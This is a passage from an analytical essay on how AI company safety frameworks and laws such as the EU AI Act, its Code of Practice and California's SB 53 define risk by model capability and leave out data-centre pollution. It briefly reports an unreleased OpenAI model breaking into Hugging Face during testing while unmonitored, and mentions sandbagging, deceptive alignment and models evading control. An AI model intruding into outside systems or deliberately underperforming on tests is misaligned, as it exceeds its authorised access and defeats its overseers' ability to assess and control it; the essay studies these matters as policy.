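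OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and makes a recommendation, which top management can reject. The data centre matters in this procedure mainly because someone might steal the weights from it.

OpenAI had to apply its highest level, Critical, for the first time in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after a few days of tests the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. This rating would mean, for example, that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In response, OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue under monitoring. It confirmed the rating on 1 September.

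*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during testing. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. Under any policy that ties protection to estimated ability, an estimate that is too low also leaves the protection too weak. OpenAI responded with monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing required, and announced that it was rewriting the framework. The 20% figure measures only compute, so it doesn't show where the extra electricity comes from.

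### Domains added and dropped

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). It modelled the policy on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The policy was mainly about weapons and about models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. In 2024 Anthropic made the automation of AI research its main threshold for autonomy instead. Version 3.4, the current version, took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the third revision in ten weeks.

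Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. It also has more than 60 pages on misalignment, where Anthropic goes beyond capability to estimate how likely its models are to misbehave and how well its monitoring would catch it. That assessment therefore covers some of the model's surroundings as well as the model.

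OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, which it called a beta version, in December 2023. Its central idea was that the company should use scientific evidence to work out in advance when it could safely keep developing or release a model. It tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion and split autonomy into separate parts, of which it fully tracks only self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a new list of "research categories", which it studies without committing to a full set of tests and thresholds. The list also includes sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

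At the same time, OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" risk labels, as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The company said these levels had played no practical part in the work. But Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above medium risk, and found safety experts divided over the new version.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Its thresholds are called critical capability levels.

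| Company | Domains in the first version | Added later | Dropped or moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons; models that copy themselves and run on their own (2023) | Automated AI research (2024); risk reports on misalignment (2026) | Self-copying, as a main threshold (2024) |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity; CBRN; persuasion; autonomy (2023) | Self-improvement as its own category; sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research categories (2025) | Persuasion dropped; nuclear, radiological and most of autonomy moved to research (2025) |
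| Google DeepMind | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine-learning research (2024) | Deceptive alignment; the rest of CBRN; harmful manipulation (2025) | Autonomy, as a separate domain (2025) |

Every addition in the table is something a model might do or help somebody do, and none concerns the resources a company consumes to make or run the model.

Legal requirements brought persuasion back into OpenAI's safety documents. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties under a Californian act and a European code of practice. The framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI has set no levels for manipulation and calls its work on it exploratory.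 Still, the company now has to report on a risk it had decided to leave out of its tracked categories, so which risks are listed depends partly on who has the power to set the list.

A company could also look for new risks, but Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve scored near zero on commitments to do so. The companies mostly worked from categories fixed in advance, a weakness they shared with Bowker's cause-of-death forms.

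### Two harms and OpenAI's five criteria

In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI explains how it decides which risks to track. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed these criteria.

The table compares two hypothetical cases. In one, a gas-fired power plant runs day and night for years to supply a data centre, and people living downwind develop more heart and lung disease. In the other, a model helps somebody make a biological weapon.

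| What OpenAI requires | Help with a biological weapon | Air pollution from the power plant |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: "a causal pathway for a severe harm in the capability area" | Passes. The model's advice gets a novice past problems that would have stopped the attempt. | Fails as worded. The pathway is well understood, but it does not go through anything the model can do. |
| Measurable: tests of "capabilities that closely track the potential for the severe harm" | Passes. Experts can score the model's answers to laboratory problems. | Fails. Sensors can measure the pollution, but a test of the model cannot. |
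| Severe: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Passes. An epidemic could kill millions. | Unclear. One plant would probably fall short. Many plants over many years might not, if OpenAI added them up. |
| Net new: impossible with the tools of 2021 and without frontier AI | Passes, because novices could not do it before. | Fails. Power plants polluted the air long before 2021. |
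| Instantaneous or irremediable: harm felt at once, or inevitable for lack of a remedy | Passes. Nobody can recall a contagious germ. | Fails. The harm builds up slowly, and the owner can fit filters or close the plant. |

The pollution fails the first two criteria because of the capability framing, which requires that a harm arise from a capability and that a capability test detect it. If OpenAI rewrote both criteria to cover any effect of building or running a model, the pollution would still fail the last two. Those reflect the logic of emergency planning, in which a company prepares for disasters that would leave no time to learn from mistakes. A planner who thought constantly about data centres could adopt them too. The disembodied view can explain part of the result, but pollution would have stayed off OpenAI's list even without that view.

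The biological case is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. Governments made biological weapons in the twentieth century, so the outcome itself is not new. It still qualifies as new because OpenAI also counts outcomes that were previously out of reach at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker. The case for counting the AI boom's pollution as new in scale is weak, because any other industry that bought as much electricity from the same plant would cause the same pollution.

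OpenAI also applies its criteria flexibly enough to include capabilities that could lead to catastrophe indirectly. It rates a model High for self-improvement when the model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Reaching that threshold doesn't itself kill anyone, but OpenAI tracks it because faster research could produce new dangers more quickly than people can oversee them.

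OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its list of risks is strong evidence against the simplest version of the causal claim, that the view of AI as disembodied decided what was listed. Persuasion is about as disembodied as a harm can be, since it takes place entirely in an exchange of words, so it should have been among the last risks removed. OpenAI dropped it because it did not meet the criteria, and said that many of its problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The same reasoning could exclude pollution, which is a physical harm.

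OpenAI's reasons for moving nuclear weapons to the research list also fit poorly with that version. It cited the secrecy of the information and physical barriers such as access to fissile material and specialised equipment. So its staff did consider the equipment an attacker would need when they judged how dangerous a model was, but they left out the equipment that OpenAI needs.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a much lower threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage "arising from a single incident". Pollution from one large plant might cause that many deaths over the years, but not in a single incident. OpenAI's general definition in the same document is wider and covers severe harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of its most advanced models. Read literally, "development" could include the smoke from generating the electricity used in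 training, but none of the four risk categories that follow covers it.

People who worry mainly about catastrophe have also criticised the criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that the policy applies only to "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong", out of concern about dangers nobody has foreseen, such as a new way for a model to escape control. Thezvi also objected to OpenAI dropping persuasion. An environmental critic could make the first objection too, but would want OpenAI to add very different things.

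### NVIDIA and Cohere

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found that most companies' frameworks converge on CBRN weapons, offensive hacking and loss of control, and that most have no threshold for racial or other discrimination. A model could systematically disadvantage Black applicants for housing or jobs without triggering any of the safeguards. Silva also notes that the companies wrote these policies themselves, without public deliberation.

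Silva describes two exceptions. NVIDIA covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, covers "harm in ordinary, non-malicious use", including discriminatory outcomes. These two cases show that a safety framework doesn't have to be about rare disasters. Cohere may have taken everyday harm seriously partly because its customers could face lawsuits over a biased hiring tool.

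Both exceptions concern what happens when people use a system. Cohere's category could cover a hospital patient whom a model treats unfairly, but not someone who breathes exhaust from the model's power supply, unless Cohere read "use" very broadly. Discrimination is also easier to fit into a framework, because testers can give a model job applications that differ only in the applicant's race and compare the answers.

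A wider scope does not make a policy stronger. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Cohere came last with 8%, Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure how firmly companies commit to managing catastrophic risk, which puts a framework with other priorities at a disadvantage. But all the scores were low, which suggests that adding pollution to the typical framework would achieve little. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many reserved the right to act only "as appropriate".

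### Why the companies keep the list short

OpenAI's main argument for a high bar is that the worst risks should receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude". It adds that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. This is a reasonable way to run an emergency policy. If OpenAI put every harm in the same document, the team that decides whether a model could help start an epidemic might spend its time on matters that other people could handle as well or better. The argument works only if those people exist and have some power to act.

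Another reason is timing. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries became safer by learning from accidents, which may not work for AI if the first serious accident is irreversible. Testing models before release gives a company a chance to act early. People can learn from chronic pollution and correct course, so this kind of policy is less necessary for it. A company also controls the release of its own models, whereas it may share a power plant with a whole region. These reasons would hold even for someone who cared a great deal about air quality.

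The reasons for sorting risks by capability are weaker for decisions that a company makes alone, such as where to build a data centre or whether to install its own gas turbines. The company can estimate the pollution before construction starts, and changing course after the building is up is expensive. An if-then rule would work well here. If the expected pollution exceeds a set level, the company must find cleaner power before it switches on the chips. But sorting risks by capability gives the safety team no reason to write such a rule.

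Companies borrowed part of their method from industries that define danger more broadly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. British nuclear engineers formally introduced it in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included it in their frameworks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety engineers traditionally count environmental damage as well as deaths and property damage. Engineers also maintain a safety case from a system's design until its retirement. The AI versions concentrate on deployment, and mostly argue that a model is safe because testers failed to find anything wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues object that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that nobody would rely only on test flights without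 crashes.

This comparison only partly supports the critics. Safety engineers are concerned with environmental damage from failures, such as a leak at a chemical plant, while environmental regulators usually deal with the smoke from a power station that is working normally. AI companies did narrow the safety engineering tradition when they borrowed from it, especially by covering less of the life cycle, but routine pollution was never central to it.

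De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, are more suspicious of the companies' reasons. They analysed 75 safety documents from three chatbot makers and found that the companies spread responsibility across themselves, users and governments without making clear who must answer for failures. In their view, this language makes the companies look like responsible stewards and limits outside oversight. OpenAI's explanation for dropping persuasion is consistent with this finding, since it left much of the problem to society. But OpenAI also said it was working with legislators in Florida and California on laws about tracing the origin of AI-generated content. Even if a close reading of the documents shows that a narrow list of risks suits the companies, it cannot establish that they chose the list for that reason.

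OpenAI's documents present the wide distribution of AI's benefits and power as an aim. The Preparedness Framework opens with the company's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", but it sets no threshold for a model whose benefits go to a few. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. They propose a limit on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", which frames even their concern about power in terms of capability.

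Companies mostly cover environmental matters outside their safety frameworks, partly because different departments handle the two subjects. Google and Microsoft, for example, publish environmental reports every year. These reports give totals for the whole company after the year is over, and nothing in them can stop a release, whereas a company can delay a model under its safety framework.

The division works less well for a company that rents its computers. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in Microsoft's data centres, so the emissions belonged first in Microsoft's accounts, where a reader could not separate them from the emissions of everything else Microsoft ran that year. A company's total carbon dioxide emissions also don't show how much soot fell on one town.

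## How laws and official reports adopted the capability test

Since 2024 the European Union, California and New York have all adopted laws on the most advanced AI models, and all three define the danger largely by what a model can do. Laws are harder to change than a company's own list of risks, which the company can rewrite at any time, as OpenAI did in 2025. They also bind companies that would prefer to address fewer risks.

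The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its aims include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, among which it counts environmental protection. Most of the Act governs AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that screens job applicants. A separate chapter governs general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other businesses build into their products. Its strictest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines by three conditions.

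- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the businesses and people who use it.

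Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than a set amount of compute.

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it had little to do with capability. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces it to studies of bank runs, in which the failure of a few local banks spread until it threatened the whole financial system. The danger came from the links between banks, and even a small bank's failure could set it off. The AI Act kept the idea of harm that spreads, but ties the source of that harm to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

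EU legislators already had a test based on the number of users. The Digital Services Act, an earlier law on online platforms, also requires companies to assess systemic risks, but it applies to any platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of how technically advanced it is. If legislators had applied only this test to AI models, they could have asked what harm a widely used model does, whether or not an older model would have done the same.

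Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use, and to protect the model's "physical infrastructure" with adequate cybersecurity. Like OpenAI's framework, the Act treats the data centre mainly as something to secure against intruders.

### Four versions of the Code of Practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote with comments from about 1,000 participants, including companies, academics, campaign groups and governments. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that follow the Code can use it to show they comply with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the signatories. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the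 chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not a signatory.

The experts wrote three drafts before the final text. Each version had a short list of risks that every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model had to assess.

| Version | Risks that signatories had to assess | Place of the environment |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Not one of the six |
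| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight, which now included automated research | In a secondary list of risks to consider |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; manipulation; loss of control | In an optional list |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | An example to draw on when looking for further risks |

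The six risks in the first draft, which the law firm DLA Piper listed in *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, closely resemble those in the companies' own safety frameworks. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) suggested that this was because the drafters needed measures that developers would agree to, and the largest developers had already published policies on these subjects. Hugging Face has an interest here, since it represents smaller developers who would find such rules expensive to follow. But the leading companies' policies did come before the draft, which is consistent with its explanation.

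Hugging Face also complained that the draft missed the main source of harm, careless commercial use of models that were becoming "universal digital infrastructure". It proposed three replacement categories: failures in critical services, leaks of personal data, and abuse on a much larger scale. None of them covers electricity, water or pollution, even though Hugging Face described the models as becoming infrastructure.

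The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) explained how the drafters had chosen its five main risks. Besides the conditions in the Act, they considered whether a harm was fast, cascading, irreversible, or something a few people could cause. They also had three practical criteria: major international reports had to recognise the risk, developers had to be able to assess it, and somebody had to have shown that assessment was possible. Emissions would have done well on these. With OpenAI's help, researchers had estimated the electricity used to train GPT-3, and Meta was publishing emissions estimates for its Llama models. But the second draft mentioned the environment only at the end of its secondary list, together with animal welfare and economic stability.

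The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the practical criteria and relied more heavily on capability. It described its main list as sharpened to focus on risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the models. It moved discrimination to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration", which also included privacy, financial stability and the environment. A company had to assess a risk from this optional list only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk and the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. According to the draft, some of the omitted risks were serious, but other laws dealt with them better.

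A week later the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, published *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). CDT argued that the draft counted a risk only if the model was advanced enough for the rules to apply and the risk came from whatever made the model advanced. This would exclude any harm that an older model could also cause, even if the newer model reached far more people. CDT pointed out that the Act's preamble says systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and that it mentions harmful bias by name.

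CDT also said, wrongly, that the draft had "altogether omitted" environmental risk, which the 2025 International AI Safety Report covered. The draft's optional list named "risk to the environment". CDT could more accurately have complained that a company had to consider the environment only under a condition that would usually let the company stop.

Discrimination is harder to reconcile with the claim that a disembodied view of AI decided what the drafters kept. A biased answer about a job applicant does harm entirely through a model's output, and a tester can find it without knowing where the data centre is, yet the drafters demoted discrimination. Chatbots' false statements, usually called hallucinations, raise a similar problem for that claim. Hacker and colleagues cite a comparison in which the older OpenAI models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made things up 40% and 29% of the time. Better models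 tend to do this less often, so the harm is hard to call specific to the best ones. The capability test can therefore exclude a harm because it becomes less common as models improve, whether or not it involves hardware.

### Whether other laws do the job

The drafters' argument about other laws is worth taking seriously, because an air quality regulator is better placed to control pollution from a chimney than an office that studies language models, and overlapping rules cost money and may not make the air cleaner. But the drafters named only the parts of the AI Act that cover finished systems, the EU's data protection regulation, the DSA and the Digital Markets Act. They named no environmental law. They addressed discrimination, privacy and illegal content, but did not explain why emissions should be left to other laws.

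CDT found gaps even for the harms the drafters had in mind. The AI Act's rules on systems may not apply when someone builds a low-risk product on a high-risk model. The DSA applies to a model's developer only if that developer also runs a very large platform or search engine.

For the environment, Le Goff (2025), in *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI*, reviewed what European law does require.

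- The AI Act makes developers document the computing resources they used to develop a model, but largely neglects the energy people use when they run it.
- The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive makes large companies report emissions and resource use. Le Goff thinks that enforcement is weak and that the data may be incomplete.
- A directive on supply chains makes large companies look for environmental harm among their suppliers, which could include data centre operators and chip makers. The Commission has postponed it.
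- Data centres need an environmental assessment before construction. These assessments look at one site at a time, so they miss the combined effect of many sites, and they do nothing about buildings that already exist.

Le Goff concludes that these rules fall short, but they do show that European officials were still aware that AI runs on machines. The officials who deal with the machines work under different laws, most of which apply to whole companies or single sites. None of these laws gives anyone a reason to delay a model because of the power it needs, whereas a company that signs the Code promises not to go ahead with a model if it finds the systemic risks unacceptable.

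### Data-centre emissions under the final Code

The final text of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* came out on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a procedure for finding systemic risks. For example, a company that trains an advanced model in a data centre powered by a gas-fired station could use it to work out whether it has to treat the emissions as a systemic risk.

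1. The company lists risks that could stem from the model. Appendix 1.1 gives the environment as an example, so emissions go on the list. The company might object that they stem from a power station and not from a model. But the Act covers risks from a model's development, and training is part of development.
2. It checks the nature of each risk. Appendix 1.2.1 repeats the three conditions in Article 3(65) as "essential characteristics", so the company has to decide whether the emissions are specific to high-impact capabilities. It can answer that less advanced models, video streaming and online banking also run on electricity from gas.
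3. It decides which risks on its list are systemic. If it accepts its own answer about specificity, it drops the emissions and has no further duty under the Code to analyse them.
4. It adds the four risks in Appendix 1.4, whatever it has decided so far. These are CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

The first step puts the emissions on the list, and the second usually removes them. Appendix 1.2.2 also lists characteristics that make a risk more serious, and carbon dioxide has some of them, since it is very hard to remove from the air and the amount grows as more people use the model. But these characteristics only contribute to the decision and cannot make up for a missing essential one.

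Even a company that kept emissions on its list would find the rest of the procedure awkward. It would have to write a scenario, test the model, set a limit on acceptable risk and reduce any risk above that limit, but testing the model would provide no information about the power station. The company could adapt the procedure by using other evidence, such as electricity bills, and setting its limit in tonnes of carbon dioxide.

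The final Code treats energy mostly as a clue to what models will be able to do. Elsewhere in the Code, Samwald and colleagues suggest forecasting trends in algorithms, compute and energy use as one way to gather evidence. Training a more powerful model usually takes more electricity, so a forecast of energy use could help a company estimate how quickly dangerous abilities might arrive.

The final text also added "concentration of power" to the examples of risks to look for. This risk is more likely than pollution to pass the second step, because if only one company has a model that can do the work of thousands of engineers, the power it gains comes from the model's capabilities. However, concentration of power is still not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

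### The case that emissions qualify

Hacker and colleagues believe that environmental harm counts as a systemic risk under the Act. Their argument depends on what it means for a risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. They set out three readings, which differ on whether emissions count.

| Reading of "specific" | Test | Result for emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Type of risk | Only the most advanced models pose this kind of risk | Fail, since all models use electricity |
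| Level of risk | The risk is significantly greater in the most advanced models | Pass, if those models use far more electricity |
| Shared capability | The risk comes from something the most advanced models can do, even if other models can do it too | Probably pass, since writing text takes electricity |

The reading based on the type of risk would defeat the law's purpose, because even help with cyberattacks is not unique to the best models. Hacker and colleagues would prefer the broad reading based on shared capabilities, but they concede that it fits badly with the Act and with the Commission's guidelines, which treat high-impact capabilities as unique to the most advanced models. They settle on a reading based on the level of risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and its preamble says that systemic risks increase with capability. A risk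 can therefore be specific to advanced models if it is much greater in them.

Hacker and colleagues argue that emissions qualify on this reading. Larger models typically need more computing and water, and "reasoning" models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer, use more energy for each reply. They also argue that environmental damage affects the EU market, citing the European Environment Agency and the European Central Bank.

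This is a reasonable reading of the law, but the risk it identifies depends on a model's power supply, which measures of ability such as Legg and Hutter's leave out. Suppose an older model causes 20,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year and an advanced one causes 200,000. The advanced model's emissions pass the test because they are ten times greater. If the company then runs that model on wind power and its emissions fall to 10,000 tonnes, they no longer pass, though the model's abilities have not changed. Hacker and colleagues can reply that the best models do use more electricity in practice, and that the law deals with actual models. That is fair, but their case then depends on a correlation that cleaner power or more efficient chips could break.

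The other conditions also cause problems. Hacker and colleagues do not explain how emissions spread along the value chain. A flaw in a model can pass into every product built on it, but smoke does not spread this way. They could argue that each new product leads people to run the model more often, which uses more electricity. The condition about the EU market also divides environmental harms by geography. Carbon dioxide from a data centre in Texas warms Europe as much as Texas, but soot from the same site harms only people nearby, and even the most generous reading of the Act would do little for them.

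If the law is so hard to interpret broadly, amending it may be better. Hacker and colleagues propose deciding which harms are systemic separately from which companies must deal with them, two questions that the current definition combines. Legislators could still limit the strictest duties to a few large developers, for instance to spare small firms, without implying that only the most advanced models cause serious harm. The proposal would also fix an oddity in the definition, under which an older model may stop counting as one of the most advanced when a better one appears, even though people use it as much as before and its data centre burns as much gas.

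Some reasons for the narrow scope of the Act and the Code are unrelated to theories of intelligence. Hacker and colleagues report that the Code's negotiators disagreed about whether to concentrate on extreme risks or to give equal weight to harms such as discrimination, and that the broader approach would have made companies' costs harder to predict. They link the Act's emphasis on the EU market to its roots in product safety law and to the treaty article behind it, which lets the EU harmonise the rules of its internal market. Product safety law usually covers harm that a product does to the people around it, while pollution from the factory generally falls under environmental law, even when the product is plainly physical, such as a toaster.

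### Two International AI Safety Reports

Civil society groups campaigning against the third draft often appealed to international science. In a joint letter that CDT (2025) published, they objected that the draft diverged from the international report on AI safety, which recognised risks to fundamental rights. Governments had asked for that report after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain.

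The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the 96 experts who worked on the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. The report covered both kinds of harm that critics say the safety field left out. Its chapter on systemic risks had sections on the labour market, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. The environment section was about eleven pages long, slightly longer than the one on loss of control, so official work on AI safety has not always ignored the physical side of AI.

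The second edition no longer has a section on the environment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limited the edition to "emerging risks", which they define as risks "that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". They acknowledge in a footnote that it is narrower than the first edition, "which also addressed issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". They also dropped the sections on market concentration and the research gap between countries, though the footnote does not mention these. The chapter on systemic risks now has two sections, one on the labour market and one on risks to human autonomy, such as the loss of critical thinking in people who rely on AI.

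Bengio and colleagues explain the change by describing an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may choose bad rules if they act early but may act too late if they wait for proof. The dilemma is worst where scientists understand least, so a careful review of the evidence is most useful there. This is a good reason to spend more pages on loss of control than on carbon dioxide, whose effects scientists understand far better, but a weaker reason to leave out market concentration, where evidence is also limited and waiting could let a few firms become too powerful to regulate.

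They also say that a narrower report complements the work of others, including the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, a mandate broad enough to include the environment and inequality. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but a government that reads only the safety report will find hacking and job losses covered together and will have to look elsewhere to compare either with pollution.

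The report and the Code of Practice had some of the same leaders. Bengio chaired both editions of the report and led the Code's working group on technical safeguards. Daniel Privitera was the lead writer of the 2025 edition and a vice-chair of the same working group. They had overseen a section on AI's electricity use, so lack of awareness does not explain the omission. They produced a broad list when governments asked for a general survey and helped produce a narrower one when they had to carry out Article 3(65). The purpose of each document explains the difference better than anyone's beliefs about the nature of AI do.

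The capability framing still shaped the result. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to the frontier of capabilities, when they could have focused on, for example, the most severe risks or those with the least evidence. Jobs stayed in partly because the number of tasks AI can take over depends on how capable it is. The executive summary lists energy, along with a shortage of data, as something that could slow progress. The Code treats energy in much the same way in its forecasts of energy use.

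The narrower edition also weakens the campaigners' argument. The AI Act requires codes to take account of international approaches, and in 2025 CDT could cite an international report that counted the environment as a systemic risk. A drafter who wants a short list of risks can now cite the latest edition of the same report.

### Single incidents in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and it is the source of the single-incident wording in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Under the act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a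 single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident condition excludes air pollution here, as it does in OpenAI's framework. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) analyses environmental damage with the same method it uses for other AI catastrophes, tracing the steps from hazard to harm. The hazard is an energy-intensive data centre, and the harm builds up continuously, without a single event to trigger it. The people who suffer may also have no connection with the companies that make or use the model. The paper shows that researchers who work on catastrophic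 risk can easily include emissions, as long as the definition does not require a sudden event.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had no single-incident condition. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model caused or materially enabled. Deaths spread over ten years could count, but the harm still had to result from a CBRN weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it. Pollution from a power station would therefore not have counted in New York either. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes to bring it closer to California's law.

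The comparison suggests that deleting "single incident" from California's law would not make it cover pollution, because the law would still count only harms in which a model does something on its list. That list is the capability framing in legal form, although lawmakers had other reasons for it. Developers have to know in advance what the law requires, and "help with a biological weapon" is easier to test for than "any large harm connected with AI". Both states also have environmental agencies, and legislators could reasonably expect those agencies to deal with power stations.

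A separate part of California's act deals with who gets to use computing power. It sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and smaller organisations more access. Legislators thus treated unequal access as a matter for public investment rather than a risk that developers must assess.

### A federal list that included the environment

In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, published NIST AI 600-1, a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI. Environmental impacts are one of the twelve risks it lists, alongside data privacy, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information. NIST suggests that organisations estimate the energy and water they use to train and run models, compare the two stages, and check whether carbon offsets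 work.

NIST could include the environment because it looked for risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and a data centre can add to pollution that also has other sources. Under the EU's definition, by contrast, a risk counts only if a company shows that it is specific to the most advanced models. Both lists deal with AI models and include weapons and cyberattacks, but because of this difference in wording, emissions are on NIST's list and optional on the EU's. However, NIST's list of twelve very different risks gives a company little idea of which to deal with first, and NIST sets no level of harm at which a company should stop.

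Federal policy then moved away from NIST's list. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind the guide in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, his administration told NIST to remove references to climate change, misinformation, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its main framework for managing AI risks.

A view of AI as disembodied software can't easily explain this change, because one of the plan's three main parts is about building AI infrastructure, including data centres, chip factories and the power supply. On the day the plan came out, Trump also signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power.

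## What safety researchers study, and why the scope stayed narrow

Companies and governments list the risks they cover in a few documents and usually explain their choices. Researchers choose their subjects one paper at a time and seldom explain what they leave out, so finding out what the AI safety field neglects requires counting papers. Recent counts give a good deal of support to the claim that the field has neglected some risks. They give less support to the claim that treating AI as disembodied software caused the neglect, because research that doesn't treat AI that way neglects many of the same subjects.

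### What 2,182 safety papers are about

For *Whose Safety?*, Silva collected 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language technology in general, and three cover ethics and society. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A related model then did a closer reading and kept only the papers with safety or ethics as a main aim, which left 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

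The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), overtaking ethics papers that year. Only 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. The proportion of safety abstracts that mentioned such harm hardly changed while the number of safety papers grew more than thirtyfold.

Part of the gap between 11% and 78% comes from the definitions. Silva defined ethics research as work on the harms AI does to people and groups, including the unjust distribution of burdens, and safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. A paper mainly about who pays for a data centre would therefore count as ethics even if a safety team wrote it. Silva acknowledges this, and chose the narrow definition because it determines which risks make companies act. The gap is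 also wider because a mention of catastrophic risk did not by itself count as a mention of harm to people, so a paper warning of an engineered epidemic could be among the 89% classed as mentioning no such harm. Still, a single sentence about discrimination or lost jobs was enough to count, and nearly nine in ten safety abstracts contained no such sentence.

The subjects within each class are more informative than the comparison between classes.

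| Main subject | Class | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Ethics | 949 |
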